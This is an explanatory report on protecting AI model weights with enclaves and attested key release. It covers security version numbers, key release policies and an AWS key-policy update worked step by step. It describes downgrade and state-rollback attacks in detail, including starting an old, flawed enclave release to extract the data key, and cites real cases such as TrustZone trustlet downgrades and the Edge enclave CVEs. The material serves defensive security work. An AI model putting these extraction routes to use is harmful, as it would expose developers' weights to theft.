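# Enclave software updates, rollback attacks and security version numbers in key release

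## How an enclave obtains the key to model weights, and why updates cause trouble

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that let a program run on somebody else's machine while keeping the program's memory unreadable to that machine's operating system and administrators. The protected program, or the whole virtual machine if the hardware protects one, is called an enclave, though many authors write "trusted execution environment". Intel, AMD and Arm design these features, and the large cloud companies rent out machines that have them.

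The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and can also sign a statement about the software inside it. AI developers can encrypt a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and give the decryption key only to an enclave whose signed statement shows that it runs approved software. Each new version of the enclave's software needs a new approval, and an old version with a known flaw can remain approved until somebody withdraws its approval.

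### Why the weights stay encrypted

A model's weights are a set of files, and a thief who copies them has the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists places where a developer may want to run a model without handing it over: a cloud provider's data centre, a smaller site nearer to users, or a customer's own servers. Its threat model assumes that the attacker controls the storage that holds the weights and everything outside the enclave on every machine at the site.

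Encrypted files can sit in such storage because no one, including the developer, can use them without the key. Techniques for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for models of this size. The weights therefore have to be unencrypted while the model runs, and this happens inside the enclave.

Building the key into the enclave's software would expose it, because the host loads that software unencrypted and anyone with access to the host can read it. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, concludes that secrets should reach a workload only after it has started and passed a check. A cautious design therefore allows for an attacker who already has the encrypted weights and a copy of every enclave release the developer has shipped. Such an attacker lacks only the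 key, so the security of the weights depends on the rule for releasing it.

The idea is older than today's large models. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes it as a standard use. A manufacturer ships devices with an encrypted machine-learning model, and a service releases the key once a device has shown that it is in an acceptable state.

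### From launch to key

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design the exchange runs as follows.

1. The host starts the enclave. The host's own software, which the developer does not trust, copies the enclave's image into memory and hands it over to the hardware.
2. The hardware measures the image. The measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fixed-length number computed from every byte of what the host loaded.
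3. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one in its shielded memory. It then obtains an attestation, a signed statement that contains the measurement and the new public key. The signing key has a certificate that leads back to the hardware's root of trust.
4. The enclave sends the attestation to the key service, which checks the signature and compares the contents with its key release policy, the rule that lists what software and firmware may have the key.
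5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the data key to the public key in the attestation and sends it back. The enclave decrypts it and then decrypts the weights.

The host carries every message between the enclave and the key service, so it can record a reply or replay an old attestation. Because the enclave supplies a fresh public key in step 3, either attack gives the host only an encrypted data key, which it can't decrypt because it never had the enclave's private key.

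There are usually two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key, which never leaves the key service, encrypts the data key. The enclave sends the wrapped data key to the service with its attestation and gets it back unwrapped. The developer can therefore store the wrapped key next to the weights, since anyone who wants to read them still has to satisfy the policy.

Where the enclave is a whole virtual machine, step 2 covers several layers. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe a system for building software inside enclaves, and their account of the measurement is typical. The hardware keeps a running value *M* and updates it for each component that loads:

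*M*ₙ = H(*M*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *d*ₙ)

Here *d*ₙ is the hash of the *n*th component, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The components are the boot firmware, the kernel, the kernel's command line, the initial file system and the rest of the image. No step can be undone, so the final value depends on everything that loaded and the order in which it loaded. The chain includes the command line because a start-up parameter can switch off a security feature without changing the kernel.

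Birkholz and colleagues call the enclave the attester. The verifier appraises its attestation, and the relying party acts on the result. A key service often serves as both verifier and relying party. The verifier's owner is the administrator who writes the appraisal rules. Depending on the policy, this person must act anywhere from hardly ever to at every release.

The policy must also cover the hardware and firmware beneath the enclave. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. ANSSI divides it into the manufacturer's part, which is the processor and its firmware, and a user-provided part, which is the workload. ANSSI notes that cloud companies often add their own code to the second part, such as the firmware that boots a virtual machine. A model usually also needs a graphics processor, which has its own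 firmware. Sound enclave software can still leak the key if the machine's firmware has a known vulnerability, so attestations include firmware versions alongside the measurement. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the versions reported by AMD's server chips cover the security processor's software and the processor's microcode, and verifiers set minimum versions to reject those with known vulnerabilities.

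ANSSI has limited confidence in this base. Attackers have regularly bypassed the protections over ten years, and the agency considers them insufficient against a hostile administrator mounting targeted attacks. It wants providers to be ready to deploy firmware fixes as soon as they appear, and users to include the TCB version in their checks. Anyone who follows this advice will update often.

### Why an update locks the enclave out

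Changing even one byte of the enclave's software produces a new measurement with no visible relation to the old one. The new measurement doesn't show whether the release corrects a typo in a log message or copies the weights to an unauthorized server, so the key service has to refuse the release in either case.

AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, a reference page for its key management service, contains a policy that allows decryption only when the image hash in the attestation matches a value written into the policy. A patched image has a different hash, so an enclave running it can't get the key until someone edits the policy.

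Even unchanged source code can produce a new measurement when it is rebuilt. Compilers embed timestamps, and parallel builds emit their output in varying order, so two builds of the same source often differ in some bytes. Arko and Asad therefore make their enclave image reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it from public source and get the same measurement. A policy owner can then confirm which source code produced a new measurement before approving it. Without reproducible builds, the owner has to trust the builder or compare binaries by hand.

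How often this happens depends on what is in the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the enclave program only loads weights, so one program can serve many models, and a well-designed one might rarely change. That is true of the developer's own code, but the image also contains a Linux kernel, language libraries and frameworks such as PyTorch. Their paper lists flaws in all of these as threats to the enclave, and other people decide when to release the fixes.

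An update requires adding the new measurement to the policy and later removing the old one. The policy has to accept both for a while because a large service does not restart all its machines at once. Forgetting to add the new measurement causes an outage that engineers notice within minutes, but forgetting to remove the old one has no visible effect. The old release can then still obtain the key no matter who starts it, including someone who wants to exploit its flaw.

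### Security version numbers

A rule such as "this release or anything safer" requires an order among releases. Hashes can only be compared for equality, so the security version number (SVN) provides that order. IETF's *CoRIM* (2026), a draft format for describing acceptable states of hardware and software, distinguishes the SVN, which typically changes only when an update matters for security, from the ordinary version number, which typically changes with every update.

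Suppose release 4.0 of an enclave has SVN 2. Release 4.1 loads weights faster and keeps SVN 2. Release 4.2 fixes a flaw that let a malformed request read the enclave's memory, so the developer gives it SVN 3. A key service that requires at least SVN 3 now rejects both earlier releases without anyone having to look up their hashes. If release 4.3 only adds features, it keeps SVN 3 and the service accepts it.

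Under the IETF draft, an SVN can never go down, because undoing a security fix is a form of attack. The draft also defines a minimum SVN, the lowest acceptable value, and treats anything below it as unsafe for normal use. The minimum is stated separately because several revisions may be in service together, and the older ones may or may not have a critical flaw. When a fix ships with a higher SVN, older releases therefore keep access until somebody raises the minimum above their SVNs.

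Processor makers also use SVNs for their own firmware. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's customer forum, describes the SVN as a value for the "security worthiness" of a component. It also calls the SVN of microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, the anti-rollback ID. When a machine loads a microcode update, the processor refuses it if its SVN is lower than the current one.

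The security version number (SVN) depends on developers' judgement about which bugs affect security. If a developer fixes a bug without realising that attackers could exploit it, the SVN doesn't increase, so no minimum SVN can exclude the broken release while allowing the repaired one.

### Three ways to name acceptable software

Key release policies identify software in three main ways, which leave the work of adding and retiring releases to different people.

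| What the policy names | Who acts to add a release | Who acts to retire one |
|---|---|---|
| A list of exact measurements | The policy owner adds the new measurement | The policy owner deletes the old measurement |
| A signer and a minimum SVN | The signer signs the release; the policy stays as it is | The signer ships a fix with a higher SVN, then the policy owner raises the minimum |
| A signed list of endorsed releases | The endorser adds the release to the list | The endorser removes it; the key service must pick up the new list |

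The list of exact measurements is the strictest option. Only builds that the policy owner has approved bit for bit can get the key, and the owner can remove one bad release without affecting the others. But the owner must edit the list for every release, including urgent patches.

A policy can avoid that edit by specifying the identity of the developer's signing key, so that any release with a valid signature passes. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* starts with such a rule for Intel enclaves, which checks no software claim except the signer. Under that rule, every enclave the developer ever signed with that key can obtain the secret, from the first release to the latest.

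A signature shows who made a release and that nobody has altered it since. The signer computes it once over fixed bytes, so it stays mathematically valid even if researchers later find a vulnerability in them. The developer cannot withdraw it, because other people have copies of the old release and its signature. Attestation has the same limit. Arko and Asad state that their attestation establishes where software came from and how it was built, but not whether the source code is safe.

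The minimum SVN is meant to fill this gap. Another of Microsoft's examples requires an SVN greater than 1 in addition to the signer, but it also pins the exact measurement, so anyone who copies it must still edit the policy at every release. To get the benefit of the second rule, a developer has to leave the measurement out and trust the signing process entirely. Someone who stole the signing key could then get the weights released to any program they wrote. The minimum can also only reject every release below a given SVN, so if the newest release turns out to be broken, the developer has to ship a replacement with a higher SVN before raising the minimum to exclude the broken one.

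With a signed list, the policy owner lets an endorser, who may be the software's vendor or an outside reviewer, choose which measurements to accept. Arko and Asad allow a verifier that does not want to follow releases itself to rely on a third party that publishes such a list. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* describes a version based on labels, which Google applies to each release of the small operating system that runs its customers' shielded workloads. The newest release is LATEST for about a month, a release is STABLE for about six months, and older ones are USABLE but unsupported. A customer's policy can require a label instead of a hash. Google Cloud recommends STABLE, because a long-running workload that requires LATEST will fail its next check when a newer image comes out.

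If researchers find a critical vulnerability, Google can withdraw the STABLE label early. This protects customers who require the label, without any change to their policies. Google will begin removing the label at the end of an image's six months on 1 April 2027, and until then an image can keep the label past that point. The labels cover only Google's operating system image, so the customer still needs a rule for the program that runs on it.

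*PDRIMA* (2025) combines these forms in a design for Arm's TrustZone, the protected area on many phone and device chips. It uses a signed list that gives each component's identifier, expected hash and minimum acceptable version. The builder embeds this list in the protected kernel's image, so changing an entry requires shipping a new kernel image, and a device that starts an old image starts with the old list.

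All three rules apply only when an enclave requests a key. An enclave that already has the data key in memory keeps it until the enclave stops, unless the system requires running enclaves to attest again at intervals.

### Old software and old data

The term "rollback" refers to two different attacks. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) calls them software rollback, more commonly known as a downgrade attack, and state rollback.

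In a downgrade attack, the attacker runs an old, genuine, vulnerable release in place of the current one. Release 4.0 of the enclave in the earlier example leaks memory when it receives a malformed request, so an intruder on the host starts 4.0 instead of 4.2. The hardware measures it correctly and the attestation is authentic. If the policy still accepts 4.0, the key service sends the data key to a program that the intruder knows how to break. Wilde and colleagues describe the same attack on stored data, in which the attacker reinstalls an outdated enclave to regain access to data that version had sealed. Sealed data is encrypted under a key that the processor derives from the enclave's identity. Intel's SGX limits the damage by making these keys depend on the SVN. A reinstalled old release cannot read data sealed by a release with a higher SVN, but it can still read data sealed under its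 own SVN.

In a state rollback, current software is given old data. An enclave cannot store files internally, so it seals them and leaves them on the host's disk. Sealing prevents the host from reading or altering a file, but the host can still replace it with an older copy, which will decrypt normally. Suppose the key service runs in an enclave and seals its list of approved releases. The developer removes release 4.0 from the list on Monday. On Tuesday the intruder restarts the key service with Sunday's file, and 4.0 is approved again.

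A minimum SVN for the key service's own software would not catch this, because that software is the right version. The key service needs a record of which file is the latest, kept where the host cannot roll it back. Wilde and colleagues use a counter that only goes up. The enclave stores the counter's value inside each sealed file and, on restart, compares the stored value with the counter's current value.

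## A key policy for frontier weights: the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

Anyone who can edit the key release policy can give themselves access to the weights, and a policy that lists exact measurements has to change with every release. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore devote much of their design to where the key service runs and who can reach it. Their paper only briefly describes how an attacker can use an old release to steal the weights if the policy isn't updated with the software.

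### Where the key service runs

The paper considers three places for the key service: the cloud provider's key management service, a machine the developer owns, and the enclave itself.

The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient option because some of these services can already check enclave attestations, so the developer only has to write a policy. Its weakness is the developer's cloud account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over an AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, finds the key that protects them, and edits the policy to add themselves, all without touching an enclave. The provider could also bypass the policy because it operates the key service, so the paper concludes that this placement breaks the assurance that the provider can't read the weights.

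Frequent updates make the account harder to protect. If a policy never changed, the developer could remove everyone's right to edit it. But a policy that lists measurements needs regular edits, so somebody has to keep that right. According to the paper, an attacker could gain it through social engineering, a compromised workstation, a leaked access token, or a recruited insider.

If the developer runs the key service on its own machine, key release no longer depends on the cloud account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, which seems too strong, because the developer's service also has a list of approved releases that somebody must be able to change. The developer must also secure a connection over an outside network, protect the keys, and write the code that checks attestations. A bug in that code could be worse than an outdated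 list, since a service that validates signatures incorrectly might release the key to an enclave the attacker wrote. But the developer can also write its own rules, including a minimum SVN, which a cloud policy may not be able to express.

If the key service runs inside the enclave, the key is created there and never leaves the shielded memory. The key must then survive restarts and updates of the key service's software, which is difficult on enclaves without persistent storage.

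For all three placements, the paper recommends logging each use of the key service to decrypt weights. For particularly risky models, it also suggests keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt. An enclave requests the key when it starts, so keeping the service offline between rollouts limits the opportunities to obtain the key with an old release. However, an enclave that crashes overnight can't restart until the service is back online. That may be tolerable for a small internal deployment, but it would be hard to accept for a public service that adds and removes machines all day.

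### Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave

Pattern Labs and Anthropic class missing policy updates as a risk that implementers introduce, separate from flaws in the underlying hardware or firmware. When a developer decommissions an enclave, it has to remove that enclave's access to decryption. If the reason was a security flaw, Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask for extra care, because an attacker could start the old release, exploit the flaw and run arbitrary code with access to the decrypted model. They call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", a name taken from the security company Akamai's research on an old enclave from Microsoft's Edge browser.

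This is a downgrade attack. The attacker in the paper's threat model already has the encrypted weights and the old image, and can find the key service credentials on the host, so the attack succeeds unless the key policy rejects the old measurement.

Finding the flaw may also be easy. Under the paper's design, every party, and possibly the public, can audit the enclave's source code to confirm that the program doesn't leak its secrets. This is a good reason to share the code, but anyone with access can compare the new release with the old one and see what the developer fixed. The old release is therefore most dangerous just after the fix appears, when the policy has to accept both releases.

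The paper doesn't set a deadline for removing a flawed release, assign anyone to do it, or propose version numbers. It does mention a second list that can become outdated as the enclave image changes. This list, used on AWS, is a file on the host that names the outside services the enclave may contact. An entry that only the old release needed leaves an unnecessary connection open, so this file belongs on the same checklist as the key policy.

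### What RAND asks of code inside the enclave

The paper takes its strictest requirements from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which the American research organisation RAND defined five security levels after interviewing about thirty experts. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Security Level 4 (SL4) and Security Level 5 (SL5) are for models that capable states would want to steal.

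At SL4, RAND asks for confidential computing, when it is available, in an enclave that resists physical attacks. Enclaves on graphics processors did not do so in 2024. The weights must be encrypted with a key that is generated inside the enclave and stored only there. The enclave may run only code that the developer has specified in advance, audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs its response, but it must have no way to output the weights or the key.

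An old release with a newly discovered flaw can still pass any start-up check of the conditions on code, because the developer specified it in advance, auditors read it and missed the flaw, and its signature is still valid. RAND's conditions for the enclave don't require the code to be current. The rule on keys also doesn't explain how a new release obtains a key that the old release generated and must not let out.

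Other measures in the same report help fill the gap. SL4 includes a list of the applications allowed to run on devices with access, and RAND wants the organisation to keep removing any it suspects of being insecure. From SL3 upward, production systems must install critical security updates within seven days or lose access. If a developer applied that rule to its enclaves, a release with a critical flaw would lose access to the key within a week after the fix.

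SL4 also requires a minimum delay, for example 24 hours, between the proposal and approval of a change to the code that handles the weights, so that several people can see the change and block it if it looks malicious. The delay stops an attacker who has compromised a few employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight. If the clock for both rules starts at about the same time, an urgent fix to the enclave therefore has between one and seven days to go from proposal to full deployment.

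For SL5, one option in the report is to keep the weights themselves, not only their keys, inside devices modelled on hardware security modules. Such modules are tamper-resistant boxes that use a secret without revealing it. The device would support only inference and fine-tuning, and the hardware would enforce those limits instead of relying only on checks of signed code. A flaw in an old software release would then no longer be enough to extract the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and considered SL5 as a whole impossible to achieve at the time. The other option is to keep the weights on a completely isolated network, although RAND expected production models to run on the specialised devices.

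### Whether anyone runs such a system

The white paper describes a design. Under its new name, Irregular, Pattern Labs presented the paper as a step toward future deployments and did not describe a running one.

Anthropic's later public plans don't mention one either. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its safety targets, lists seven candidate projects as of February 2026, including a study of whether the company could adopt confidential computing throughout model research and development. By April the company had started two others, a mock-up of a highly secure research environment and a method for proving which weights produced an output. In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". The roadmap doesn't mention releasing keys only after attestation, which is a separate protection from network isolation. But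 Anthropic redacts the public version, partly to avoid informing attackers about its current protections, so the omission is weak evidence.

Anthropic has described at least one protection that works regardless of which software release is running. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the measures introduced with Claude Opus 4 limit outbound traffic to prevent anyone from taking the full set of weights.

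Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, does offer a service inside enclaves. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes Model Vault Encrypted, which runs inference in a confidential virtual machine and uses an Intel service to verify attestations. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the goal is to keep customers' prompts and responses from everyone who operates the service, including Cohere. The product is evidence that a developer can serve models from attested machines, but not that a developer has made the key to its own weights depend on attestation. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture that makes the key depend on attestation for models run on customers' machines, but it is also a design rather than a deployed system.

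### One update, worked through

Suppose a developer uses this design with AWS's key management service and runs release A of its enclave on several hundred machines. Engineers find that a malformed request can make A reveal part of its memory, and they write release B to fix it. The developer keeps the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key in ordinary storage, and the wrapping key in AWS's service.

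The policy on the wrapping key lets the machines' role, the identity under which they call AWS, use the Decrypt operation on one condition. The request must carry an attestation from a Nitro enclave, AWS's type of enclave, whose image digest is on the list. While the machines are moving from A to B, the core of the policy looks like this:

```
"Action": "kms:Decrypt",
"Condition": {
  "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
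    "kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": [
      "digest of release A",
      "digest of release B"
    ]
  }
}
```

AWS treats several values under one condition as alternatives, so either digest is enough. The table shows what each stage allows.

| Stage | Digests on the list | An enclave that starts with A | An enclave that starts with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serves | A | Gets the data key | Gets a refusal |
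| Developer approves B | A and B | Gets the data key | Gets the data key |
| Machines move to B | A and B | Gets the data key | Gets the data key |
| Developer removes A | B | Gets a refusal | Gets the data key |

At first only A is on the list, so if an engineer installs B on a machine too early, the enclave has no model to serve.

To approve B, the developer reviews the source, builds the image, and has a second party rebuild it to confirm the digest. Someone with permission to edit the policy then adds the digest. The review has to be complete before this edit, because B can then obtain the data key on any machine that has the role. Adding the digest early for testing gives unreviewed code access to the weights.

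Operators then move the machines to B in batches. They direct traffic away from a machine, stop its A enclave, start B and wait for B to load the weights. A stays on the list throughout so that an A enclave can restart if it crashes before its machine's turn. During this stage, the developer is releasing the key to software it knows is flawed.

The operator removes A's digest in a second edit to the policy, after which any key request from A fails. Before making this edit, the operator can check CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, which records the image digest of each enclave's request, to see whether any machine is still requesting the key with A's digest. A machine that rarely restarts may not appear in recent entries, so the operator also needs an inventory of running enclaves.

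A longer sample policy from AWS requires seven values to all match, including the image digest under two different names. An operator who adds B's digest under only one name therefore locks B out. Removing A's digest from either is enough to exclude A. Some of the other values describe parts of the image, such as the kernel, and stay the same if B changes only the application. Others describe the machine that hosts the enclave. One identifies the machine's role, which prevents someone with stolen credentials from running the same image in an unrelated account. Another identifies a single machine, which would be impractical for a fleet of several hundred.

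None of these conditions includes an SVN, so the developer has to name every release. A policy could instead check only the hash of the certificate that signed the image, but then it would admit A as well as B.

A developer might treat the whole virtual machine as the enclave in order to include the graphics processors. AWS offers similar attestation conditions for whole virtual machines through NitroTPM. The measurements differ, but the developer still has to add B, move the machines and remove A.

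### If A stays on the list

If nobody makes the second edit, the policy stays as shown in the third row of the table. B serves customers normally, but an attacker who controls one host can still start A and use its flaw to read the data key.

Old digests also accumulate if they are not removed. After twelve monthly updates the list contains thirteen digests, and the weights are only as safe as the least secure of those releases, because an attacker can compare them all and choose which one to exploit.

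The audit log would show A's digest during the attack. A developer could set an alarm for any digest that the fleet no longer runs, and false alarms should be very rare once the move is complete. The alarm would come too late to prevent the theft, however, because AWS logs a request only after the key service has answered it. While A and B are both in service, the alarm is of no use because an attacker's A enclave looks like an ordinary restart.

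A more reliable precaution is to give A's permission an expiry date. AWS policies can test the current date, so when the developer approves B, it can put A's digest in a separate statement that stops applying after, say, seven days. A's access then ends even if everyone forgets about it. If the move to B takes longer than planned, enclaves running A that crash after the expiry date can't restart. Engineers notice within minutes, and the developer has to extend the date deliberately. An expiry date set too early is much easier to catch than an old permission that someone forgot to delete.

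### If B has to be withdrawn

Suppose B is found to be faulty halfway through the move. The operator can delete B's digest, stop the B enclaves and return those machines to A. The policy change takes a single edit because A is still on the list, but going back to A restores the memory flaw that B fixed. If B is merely slow, the developer may prefer to keep it in service while writing release C. If B has a worse security hole than A, the operator must either remove B at once and accept A's flaw or shut the service down.

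Deleting B is a harder decision after A's removal because it leaves no approved release. Enclaves already running B continue to serve, but none can restart, so the service loses capacity with each crash. The developer can put A back on the list or wait for C, which takes at least a day if it follows RAND's 24-hour example.

This possibility gives operators a good reason to keep A on the list for a while after moving to B, in case B fails. Unlike a minimum SVN, an exact list lets the developer restore one particular old release without readmitting all the others with the same SVN. A better fallback is a version of A with only the security fix added. The developer can move the fleet to that version first and ship B's new features later. If the features cause trouble, the operator can return to the patched version of A, which the fleet has already run.

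### What removing a release does not undo

Removing A's digest doesn't affect an enclave that is already running A and holds the data key. Until the operator stops that enclave, an attacker can exploit A's flaw without contacting the key service. If the attacker controls the host, the operator can't be sure that an order to stop the enclave has worked.

The policy may not be the only source of permission. AWS allows grants, which add permissions to a key without changing its policy. If the machines' role has a grant to decrypt, deleting A's digest doesn't cancel it. Deleting the digest also doesn't affect any other policy statement that allows decryption without the attestation condition. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a general warning that if any rule accepts a request from outside the enclave, whoever sends that request can decrypt the model. Retiring a release should therefore include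 checking every permission on the wrapping key.

Changing the policy cannot recall a data key that has already leaked. An attacker who ran A last month and read the key from its memory no longer needs an enclave or the key service. The key decrypts every copy of the weights that the developer encrypted with it, including any it encrypts after removing A.

The developer also cannot recall stolen ciphertext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count the theft of encrypted weights as a risk in its own right, because a thief can keep the files until a way to decrypt them appears, such as a future compromise of the key service or advances in code-breaking. The thief could also use a vulnerable release that is still on the list, or one that the developer puts back on the list during an outage.

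### Changing the wrapping key or re-encrypting the weights

A developer that suspects a leak can change the wrapping key, the data key or both. The costs are very different. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put today's largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, so take a model with one trillion parameters stored at one byte each:

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte

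The data key for 256-bit encryption, the strength that RAND asks for from SL2 upward, is 32 bytes long. To change the wrapping key, the developer has the key service decrypt the data key with the old wrapping key and encrypt it again with a new one. The terabyte of encrypted weights doesn't change, so the operation takes a fraction of a second. If fifty sites each store a copy of the wrapped data key, the developer replaces fifty small files.

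Re-encrypting the weights requires a new data key and a pass through the whole terabyte, which is about thirty billion times the size of a 256-bit key. At one gigabyte per second, the pass takes around 17 minutes. Each site then needs a full copy of the new files, because the new ciphertext has nothing in common with the old. For 50 sites, that means transferring 50 terabytes. The sites also need storage for both versions until they have switched over. A company that serves a model of this size could manage this work, but it is too much trouble for a routine update.

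The pass handles unencrypted weights, so it needs its own approved enclave. With AWS, the policy must let that enclave generate a new data key as well as decrypt the old one. The developer must also stay within the cipher's limits. AES-GCM, one of the algorithms the paper mentions, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one message, so a terabyte needs at least 15 messages, each with its own nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the size of weights makes it easier to exceed such limits, and that encrypting the same weights again under the same key can count toward them.

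Changing the wrapping key helps when the old wrapping key, or the permissions on it, can no longer be trusted. The developer creates a new key whose policy lists only B, wraps the data key under it, and disables the old wrapping key. Forgotten digests and grants on the old key then become useless, even to an attacker who saved the old wrapped data key. This works only if the developer disables the old key. Key services commonly keep earlier versions of a key so that old files stay readable, and that kind of rotation doesn't remove anyone's access.

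Replacing the wrapping key does not protect the weights if an attacker has already read the data key, because the same 32-byte data key still decrypts them. The developer has to re-encrypt the weights with a new data key. The old files remain readable with the old key, so the developer also has to delete them at every site and in every backup.

If an attacker has the data key but hasn't yet copied the encrypted weights, re-encrypting them under a new key and deleting the old files may still save the model. If the attacker already has the files, the weights are lost, and a new data key protects only later models. The paper's threat model assumes the attacker has the encrypted weights from the start, so a developer who accepts that assumption has to treat a leaked data key as the loss of the weights.

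Using a different data key at each site limits the damage if a key is stolen. A key taken from a vulnerable enclave in one data centre decrypts only that data centre's files, so an attacker who copied the weights from another site can't use it. Each site needs a separate encryption pass, which for fifty sites takes about 14 hours in total at one gigabyte per second, or less if the sites do it in parallel. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly recommend against using the same key in the key service to protect too many copies of a model.

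## Old signed releases that still ran: an Edge enclave and the Windows boot loader

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's warning about decommissioned enclaves has precedents on ordinary phones and PCs. In two cases, Microsoft had fixed a flaw, but fully updated computers would still run the old, vulnerable release because its signature was valid. In one of these cases, the old release also received a key.

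### An early account from phones

*Downgrade Attack on TrustZone* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) described the problem on Arm's TrustZone, a protected area of a phone's chip that runs small programs called trustlets for jobs such as authentication and copy protection. TrustZone's operating system checks each trustlet's signature before loading it. Phone makers often signed successive releases with the same key, so old trustlets still passed the check.

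The researchers tried this on Google's Nexus 5 and Nexus 6, Samsung's Galaxy S7 and Huawei's Mate 9, and all four phones accepted old trustlets. On the Nexus 6, they restored an old version of the trustlet for Widevine, a copy-protection system, and could again use a published exploit that an update had blocked. On the Nexus 5, they could downgrade even the protected operating system and the boot loader.

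The attacker first needs full control of the phone's ordinary operating system. This is hard to get, but enclaves are supposed to withstand an attacker who has it.

Qualcomm, which made the chips in some of these phones, already had a version field for this purpose. Most of the software images Chen and colleagues examined had it set to 0, so no release ranked above any other. Phone makers told the researchers that a complete fix would cost too much for old devices, that the attack works only in combination with another vulnerability, and that some users want to downgrade. The second argument is weak, because a downgrade brings back vulnerabilities the maker has already fixed. Samsung did add protection against downgrades, starting with the Galaxy S8.

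### The Edge enclave

Windows has its own kind of enclave, based on virtualization-based security (VBS). A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, divides memory into two trust levels, and the ordinary Windows kernel can't read the upper one. A program can load a module (a library file) into an enclave at the upper level and keep secrets there.

Windows accepts only modules signed with a special certificate from Microsoft. However, Akamai points out that any program can load any signed module.

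Microsoft's Edge browser came with one of these modules, apparently to protect the user's settings. Alex Gough of Google's Chrome security team found that the module didn't check the memory addresses a calling program gave it, so a caller could make the enclave reveal or overwrite its own shielded memory. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists this flaw as CVE-2023-36880.

Microsoft added the missing check, but according to Outflank's *Secure Enclaves for Offensive Operations (Part II)*, a caller could still change the values after the module had checked them and before it used them. Microsoft fixed this separately as CVE-2024-21423. A policy's minimum version would therefore have needed to increase twice, once for each fix.

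Neither fix affected copies of the old file. An update replaces Edge's module on a given computer, but an attacker can bring the old one from elsewhere, and its signature still verifies. In 2025, Akamai looked for a signed enclave module with a known vulnerability and used this one. Its researchers moved data into and out of the enclave and showed that malware could hide there from security software that scans memory. They couldn't load their own code into the enclave, because Windows stops enclaves from running code created after start-up. Akamai described attacks through enclaves as still largely theoretical.

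Akamai's work exposed no secrets. An attacker who starts the old Edge module gets a new, empty enclave, which is useful mainly as a hiding place. The old module threatens secrets if it can obtain something the current release is supposed to protect, either from a key service or by unsealing stored data.

Windows lets the developer choose a rule for unsealing data, and Microsoft lists five. Two require the same code, either in every module of the enclave or in its main module. The other three require only the same author, the same product family or the same image identifier, and none of these three sets a minimum version. Under any of them, an old release with the same identifiers can unseal data sealed by the repaired release. The same-code rules prevent this, but they also stop the repaired release from reading the old release's data, so the developer has to find another way to move the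 data across.

Microsoft's *EnclaveUnsealData function (winenclaveapi.h)* describes a partial remedy. When an enclave unseals data, Windows can return the identity of the enclave that sealed it, including its SVN. A new release can therefore reject data from a release the developer no longer trusts. This check doesn't stop an old release from unsealing a new release's data, because the developer can't add the check to code that has already shipped.

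### What Windows offers for refusing old enclaves

A Windows enclave's author gives each module an SVN and can set a minimum SVN for each module the enclave imports. According to Microsoft's *IMAGE_ENCLAVE_IMPORT structure (winnt.h)*, Windows rejects an imported module whose SVN is below the minimum, and a minimum of zero turns the check off.

This protects a current enclave from an outdated library, but it doesn't protect Windows from an outdated enclave, because the host program chooses the main module and no minimum applies to that choice. If an attacker loads the old Edge module directly, the check doesn't run.

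A remote key service is in a better position because the identity of a Windows enclave includes SVNs for the main module, the platform and the secure kernel, the small operating system that manages the upper trust level. A service that receives these SVNs can refuse an old module even when the attacker controls the computer, but only if the module's developer has raised its SVN. In the sample code of Microsoft's *Development guide for Virtualization-based security (VBS) Enclaves*, the SVN is 0. The sample has a comment in capital letters against shipping an enclave with debugging enabled, but no guidance on when to raise the SVN. A developer who copies the sample and never raises the SVN has the same problem the phone makers had in 2017.

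The service also has to check the secure kernel's security version number, because the software beneath Windows enclaves has had its own rollback problem. Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) explains that an attacker with administrator rights could replace updated system files with older ones, bringing back VBS flaws that had been fixed. Microsoft offers a signed policy that blocks the old files, but administrators have to choose to deploy it. Windows then locks the policy to the computer by adding a variable to its firmware.

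In March 2025 Microsoft also introduced a "strict memory" option, which stops an enclave from accessing the host program's memory except through two dedicated functions. This makes mistakes like the one in the Edge module harder to exploit, but only in new or rebuilt enclaves. Microsoft signed the flawed module before the option existed, so the option doesn't protect it.

### bitpixie: the disk key goes to an old boot loader

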